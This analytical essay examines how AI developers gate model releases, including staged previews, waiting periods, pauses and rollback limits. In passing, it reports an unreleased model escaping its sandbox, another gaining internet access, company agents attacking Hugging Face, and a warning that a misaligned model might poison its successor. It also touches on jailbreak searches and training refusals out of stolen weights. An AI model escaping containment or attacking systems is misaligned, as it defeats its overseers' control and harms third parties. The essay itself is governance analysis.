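Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners, the first time the government had made such a request before a release. OpenAI agreed but said this shouldn't become the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that a presidential order earlier in June had called for a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release.

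Much of the testing came before the preview. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia's A100 chips, on automated searches for jailbreaks that work in many situations. That is roughly 1,000 chips running for a month. It also found that the strongest version, Sol, could discover bugs in the software behind Chrome and Firefox but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. During the preview, outside experts kept attacking the safeguards while the partners' daily work showed whether the filters got in the way. OpenAI offered the models only through its programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, so the preview did not test how they would behave with ChatGPT's users.

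According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch very soon, barring any concerns during the additional testing. This is the weaker of the two rules for missing tests, since the launch goes ahead unless somebody finds a problem. The Commerce Department approved the wider launch after further government tests, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, which cites Axios. OpenAI had said at the start of the preview that it expected to release the models in "the coming weeks", and its announcement did not name any result the models had to achieve first.

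Google gave similar reasons for restricting Gemini 4 Carbon, saying that it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing and wanted to keep adjusting its safeguards. It had already published many test results. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) lists some of them. Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding real vulnerabilities, which Google ran without the model's safeguards. In another test, no attempt to hijack Carbon with hidden instructions succeeded. If that test made 1,000 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

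*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on November 10. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the release covered businesses, paying developers and subscribers to Google's $100-a-month plan. It is unclear whether a particular test result prompted the release.

The GPT-5.6 and Carbon previews both lasted 13 days, which may well be a coincidence. The announced dates can understate how long outsiders have used a model. KIberblick notes that the security company Wiz used Carbon's predecessor, Argon, to find a set of flaws on August 19, almost two months before Google released it generally.

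### How quickly people start using a new model

Under Mozilla's 2011 system, a change to Firefox spent at least 84 days in test channels before its public release. The GPT-4o update went from a small trial to all of ChatGPT in about two days. Firefox now also completes its final rollout in two days, so the main difference is in the earlier stages. A fault that harmed one in a million ChatGPT users each week would have harmed about 500 people in the first week. At the same rate, a fault in Firefox would have taken almost a year to cause 500 cases of harm among its ten million Beta testers.

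Businesses can also move to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life is six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old, based on data from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from applications to AI models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026* (2026) reports that the share of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) going to the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose from under 1% to 17% in a month. GLM 5.2 was among the gateway's most used models within two weeks of its release, according to the *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026).

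The companies that buy Vercel's gateway have chosen a service that makes switching models easy, so they probably switch more often than other companies. The gateway's traffic also grew 29% in June. After two months of growth at that rate, 40% of the traffic would be new. New applications could therefore send a lot of traffic to new models even if no existing application switched.

A survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees suggests that companies switch models more slowly than Vercel's figures imply. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year. Of these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. Both sets of figures could be right, because Vercel counts tokens while the survey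 counts companies, and a few heavy users can shift a lot of tokens to a new model.

If Vercel's figures are roughly typical, much of the world's AI use depends on models that the public has had for less than two months. Most of the code in a new version of Firefox has been in use for years, but a new AI model may behave differently than the last one on any task.

### Where rollback fails

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in a day because it ran every copy on its own servers, but the rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's bad advice. Going back can also be harder for business customers than it was for ChatGPT's users, because a company that has spent weeks adapting its software to a new model may need more engineering work before the old one works properly again.

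A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. It can release a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the faulty one can keep using it and can train away its refusals. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that models with downloadable weights handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026. The companies that host these models could agree to stop offering a dangerous one, but this would not affect private copies.

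Suppose a fault does the same amount of harm each day for each user of the model. If OpenAI withdraws the model after five days, the fault does five days' worth of harm. If the weights are public and half of the remaining users stop using the model every six weeks, the total is 42/ln 2, or about 61 days' worth at the initial rate. This underestimates the harm from deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds the fault useful has no reason to stop. A developer that intends to publish weights could reduce the risk by first offering the model only on its own servers, where it can still withdraw it.

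Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because the developer may not know who has them or even that a theft happened. Most of the restrictions described above would also stop working, because classifiers, account checks and usage logs run alongside the model on the developer's servers, and a thief would have no reason to install them. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, someone who stole the weights behind the public version would also get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. The weights can be stolen even if the public launch is cancelled, so the developer needs good security before it decides whether to release the model.

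A gate at public launch also does not prevent harm during internal deployment. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and others, there was no public release to postpone or reverse. OpenAI could stop the agents and go back to an earlier checkpoint, but the other companies would still have had to deal with the attack.

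## Waiting periods and pauses for AI models

A developer that wants a gate before internal use, as well as before public launch, can set a minimum wait for every new model. Nobody may then use the model for a stated purpose until a set number of days has passed, which is in effect a compulsory soak time. HealthCare.gov and TSB had launch deadlines, and managers cut tests to meet them. A minimum wait sets the earliest date instead, so testers keep their full time even if the model arrives late.

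Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period for American law on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. Under his proposal, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The rule is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, which applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

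### What starts the clock and what has to wait

Earlier in November, Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) had described a similar scheme in more detail. The developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so changing even one weight produces a different hash. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

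The table compares these rules with two others. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that only models at least nine months old should do AI research. Brinton proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models for this research.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Length | What has to wait |
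|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | The end of training | 60 to 90 days at first | Improving future frontier models |
| Anthropic's trial | The end of training | 14 days | Research on making future models more capable |
| Wang's scheme | Filing a hash with an auditor | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |
| Lifland and colleagues | The end of training | Nine months | AI research |
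| Brinton | No clock | Until public release | Internal research |

When a waiting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer saves a first usable checkpoint 80 days before training ends. A 60-day wait that starts with that checkpoint ends before the model is finished and doesn't delay it, while one that starts with the final checkpoint delays the model by 60 days. Wang's rule avoids this problem because every checkpoint has its own hash and its own wait.

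This kind of wait delays the use of each model without making new models less frequent. If the developer files a new model's hash every five days under a 10-day rule, staff get a new model every five days, each at least 10 days old. Firefox's 2011 channels worked the same way.

A developer might also try to avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. If the rule covers any model at least 20% better than the one before, a developer that improves its model by 5% at a time would never have to wait. Wang therefore compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so the fourth 5% improvement would trigger the rule. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" does not specify which earlier model to compare against.

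None of the waits in the table requires, by itself, that the model pass a test. Wang mentions waiting until the model meets some condition, but prefers a fixed number of days. Amodei would leave safety testing and blocking to other rules. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training or internal deployment, outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a model that was too dangerous. Without rules like these, a model could go into use on day 61 even if it had failed every test.

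Someone also has to check that the developer waits. The hash proves that the weights existed on a certain date, but it can't prove that nobody has used them since. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would need verified records of what the company's computers were doing, because staff could otherwise run the model on unmonitored machines.

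Model weights can be stolen during a waiting period, even if the wait is perfectly enforced. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also discusses this risk. To avoid it, a developer would have to postpone training.

### How much delay a wait produces

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much Amodei's proposal would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They used a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

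The delay is longer than the wait because slower research makes the next models arrive later, which slows research further. But the delay is much shorter than it would be if all work stopped during each wait. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows both effects. Let C be the capability of the newest AI model and L the length of the wait. If the speed of progress is proportional to the capability of the model that researchers may use, then

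dC/dt = r·C(t − L).

Capability then grows exponentially at a rate λ that satisfies λ = r·e^(−λL). Suppose capability would double every 120 days without a wait. With a 60-day wait, researchers always use a model about 23% less capable than the newest, and doubling takes 157 days. If superintelligence is three doublings away, it arrives after about 470 days instead of 360, a delay of 110 days. With the same three doublings, a 14-day wait delays it by 28 days. If superintelligence is six doublings away, the 60-day wait delays it by about 219 days. The delay therefore depends heavily on how far away superintelligence is when the rule begins, and on how much of the research AI does.

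The AI Futures Project published its own estimates the day before Gould and Bostock. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

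These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so it would probably cause less delay. The two sets of estimates are similar, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other.

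Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". If the estimates are roughly right, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate a gain of about a year from a different rule, which would limit developers to spending 15% of their computing power on research that makes AI more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) prefers combining such a cap with a wait, because the cap works immediately and the wait has longer-lasting benefits. Larsen, Dean and Lifland all work on the AI Futures Project's proposals, so the figure for the cap deserves the same caution as the others.

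### Delay and better testing are different aims

A waiting period, like a package cooldown, helps find faults only if someone uses the time to look for them. Even if nobody does, the wait still slows the cycle in which AI improves AI, though it may not make anyone safer in other ways. A developer could also learn much more in the same two weeks, without any delay, by doubling its testing staff.

How long a waiting period should be depends on its aim. Someone who wants to give governments time to write laws will judge a wait by the months it adds, and may consider 37 days too short to be useful. Testers need a wait long enough for faults to appear. Fourteen days contain ten working days, and 60 days contain about 43. Neither is enough in every case, and 14 days cannot reveal an agent that goes wrong only in its third week of continuous work. Wang suggests raising the minimum over time because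 more capable models have problems that are hard to find quickly, such as those involving groups of agents, long tasks or memory.

The restrictions during a waiting period also affect what testers can learn. Under Wang's scheme, staff couldn't use a model for ordinary work during the wait, so testers would have to imitate the kind of use that exposed new failures in OpenAI's model for long tasks. Anthropic's trial, as Lotz describes it, blocks only research on more capable models. Staff could use the new model for other work during those two weeks, which would give testers more realistic evidence but expose the company to more risk.

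Lifland sees the 14-day trial partly as practice, which seems a good reason for it. Anthropic can learn how to define a new model, how to keep researchers from using it and how often researchers ask for exceptions before anyone depends on a longer wait.

### What the rules already require

Current rules mostly concern tests and reports before public release. The EU comes closest to specifying a length of time. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. The code does not bar the developer's own staff from using the model during that time.

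miclchen quotes a similar figure from AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, which considers at least 20 business days often necessary for substantially new systems. The best-documented case is about as long. METR received access to GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released the model on August 7, exactly 20 weekdays later. METR's active work took three weeks of that time, and it shared preliminary results on August 1. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have had six days to respond before the launch.

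California's SB 53 requires a report but does not specify how much testing a developer must do. *Beware delaying public deployment* summarises the law as covering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on its catastrophic risks, its evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. A developer could meet these requirements after two days of tests or after two months. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027.

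The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
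- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it has complied.

Auditors have no deadline, and developers don't have to wait for them before launching a model. The early government access that a presidential order called for in June is also voluntary. The government can still intervene in a particular case, as it did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5, but a developer can't plan its tests around an order it doesn't expect.

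Anthropic's 14-day trial goes beyond these rules in one respect, because it restricts the company's own researchers. But it is half as long as the testing period the EU code recommends.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Safety concerns overrode developers' plans several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table lists five decisions, and the last column gives either the condition for restarting or the changes the company linked to the restart.

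| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 7 | Tests could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra | Internal work on Astra without stricter security | Open-ended | Each activity had to meet the stricter requirements |
| OpenAI, August 18 | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Stronger safeguards |
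| OpenAI, September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Tighter containment |
| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security by January |
| Anthropic, releases | Concern that safety would fall behind development | General release of new advanced models | No end date reported | Safety and security measures that keep pace |

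OpenAI at first halted only some of its work on Astra, which was still in development. Tests over a few days had shown that the model was much better at coding and cybersecurity than expected of earlier models. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, but continued to test the model (Li, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*). It also began to monitor all use of Astra and tightened its test environments.

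This is a readiness gate in the strict sense. OpenAI did not need proof that Astra was dangerous to pause an activity, and the activity could resume once it was secure enough, regardless of the date. OpenAI also stopped the riskier work while continuing to test how risky the model was.

Eleven days later, OpenAI went further, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to run in, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios described it as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

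A pause with a length set in advance is partly a fixed schedule. Two weeks may be enough to repair a known weakness in a sandbox, but it is harder to predict how long it will take to find out why a model tried to leave it. Once managers have announced a two-week pause, a researcher who needs a third week has to ask for it.

The third pause ran from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Unlike the first decision, this one also stopped evaluations. That makes sense if testing a model gives it a chance to escape, but it also kept OpenAI's testers from using those 11 days to learn more about how the models behaved. By November, frontier training ran without live internet access, the company's strongest models were continually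 testing the containment, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Containment failures led to both the August 18 pause and the September pause, which began less than three weeks after the August pause was due to end. The new safeguards may have prevented the first kind of failure but not the second, or OpenAI may have become better at noticing such events. In either case, the end of a pause was weak evidence that OpenAI had solved the general problem. All three decisions also came after OpenAI had trained a model that worried it.

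### Anthropic's two decisions

Anthropic has delayed the training of one future model and, separately, held back the general release of new advanced models. Press reports often treat these as the same decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in release but attributes it to the training delay. CyberScoop's summary of its story *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release.

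The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, which does not affect the models it already sells, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his reason as "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

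Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety work, after moving dozens in the previous months. Six weeks of waiting would improve security very little if the same people kept doing the same jobs.

The delay could last longer than six weeks, because Amodei wrote that Anthropic could postpone the training again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company has announced both a date and a readiness gate, but it has published no measure for the gate and will itself decide whether it is satisfied. In January, its managers will be in much the same position as TSB's board, with a publicly known date and a standard open to argument, although it helps that they said beforehand that the date might move.

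Delaying pretraining is the only one of these measures that postpones the existence of the weights, so during the delay there is no new model that could be stolen or escape. But it may postpone dangerous abilities very little. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones them by a median of only two or three days, because research on better methods continues and the company can keep improving its existing models. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

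Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its rivals, six weeks is nearly half the lead. The two judgments are compatible, because giving up six weeks can matter a lot to a company and still have little effect on when the technology arrives.

The hold on general releases is instead meant to let Anthropic's safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco. Lotz mentions paused launches among the company's voluntary practices but doesn't say how long they last. Until the hold ends, outsiders can't judge what evidence would be enough to end it.

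Such a hold also leaves the models inside the company, which some people think makes matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written before the hold, argues that the model that does AI research has the greatest influence on later models, so a gate at public launch comes too late to stop a badly behaved model from shaping its successors. Apollo Research also warns that a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. Meanwhile, the public falls further behind the company in access to new models. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on February 24, 2026, and four months later the public still did not have it.

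Brinton tried to measure this gap for Anthropic's models from late February to late September. The average was about 5 points on an index of AI capability, or 5.4 counting the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable, so restricting a public model widened the gap slightly.

The argument against holding models back is weaker when the main danger is misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that public release can help rivals with their own AI research. It tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down training and internal use. Anthropic now slows both a little, through the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait, but these measures are narrower than the hold on releases.

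### A minimum can become the norm

If a rule requires 60 days of testing, a developer that would have tested for 90 may stop at 60. Suppose three developers would otherwise test their models for 10, 30 and 90 days. If all of them settle on 60, the average rises from 43 days to 60, and the most careless developer tests for 50 days longer. But the most careful one tests for 30 days less, and the rule would do more harm than good if that developer also has the most dangerous model.

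There is little direct evidence on whether this would happen, because no AI developer has been subject to such a rule for long. METR had 20 weekdays with GPT-5, which is exactly the EU code's minimum, but this is probably a coincidence, since it was one case and the code had only just appeared.

The more serious danger is that people will treat the end of the waiting period as approval. On day 60, researchers waiting for the new model will ask why they can't have it, and the testers will have to give a reason. The burden of proof shifted in the same way at HealthCare.gov and TSB. A rule could prevent this by requiring both the full waiting period and a named person's signed decision that the tests are complete and the results acceptable. Amodei's agency could also extend the period for a particular model, but it would need to know about a problem before the period ended.

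### Work piles up behind a freeze

Software engineers have long complained that changes accumulate during a freeze. In *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), two Netflix employees say that when the company stops deploying software after a failure, bugs and security holes stay unrepaired, and the accumulated changes reach users all at once when the freeze ends. Netflix replaced its blanket freezes with rules that depend on how important a service is, how much damage a failure could do and how well the change has passed its tests. The two employees designed the new system, and their summary gives no failure rates from before and after.

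An AI developer can't fully copy this solution, because it can't release the safe parts of a model's weights and hold back the rest. But it faces the same accumulation. In the example in Anthropic's policy, methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that starts six weeks late gets about 13% more out of the same computers, so the resulting model may improve more on its predecessor and give testers more new behaviour to examine at once.

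Wang designed the scheme to let developers keep training during the wait, partly because improvements in methods would otherwise build up and take effect together. A ban on training the next checkpoint would also give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. However, if training continues, the newest model may be well ahead of the one testers are examining.

Compulsory waits need an exception for repairs, because delaying the corrected version of a model that is already causing damage would prolong the damage. Wang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early for a specific incident, subject to later confirmation by the body that sets the rules. This exception is narrower than the one for security updates in GitHub's cooldown, which applies automatically. The narrower version seems right for AI models, since new weights can introduce new faults along with the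 repair.

### Whether rivals gain

A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Fourteen days is a small part of a lead of a few months, but 60 to 90 days could be most of it. This is the main reason to require a long wait by law, which would apply to every American developer and leave their order roughly unchanged. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the pretraining delay. The rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay, because the same essay contained other news and rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated that weekend.

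An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, and that a research lead of a few months matters less. Parrack argues that as AI does more of the work, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so the United States could slow down and later accelerate faster than China. This could fail, for example, if China pooled its computers and American companies did not, or if export controls on chips broke down.

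Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models' answers and might steal American methods. This is plausible if the wait delays the whole frontier. A hold on public release would cut off Chinese companies' access to the answers sooner, but it would not prevent theft.

How much rivals would gain depends mostly on how long the wait lasts. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is far longer than the American lead and would therefore require an agreement with China. A 60-day wait is short enough that the United States could probably accept it without such an agreement.
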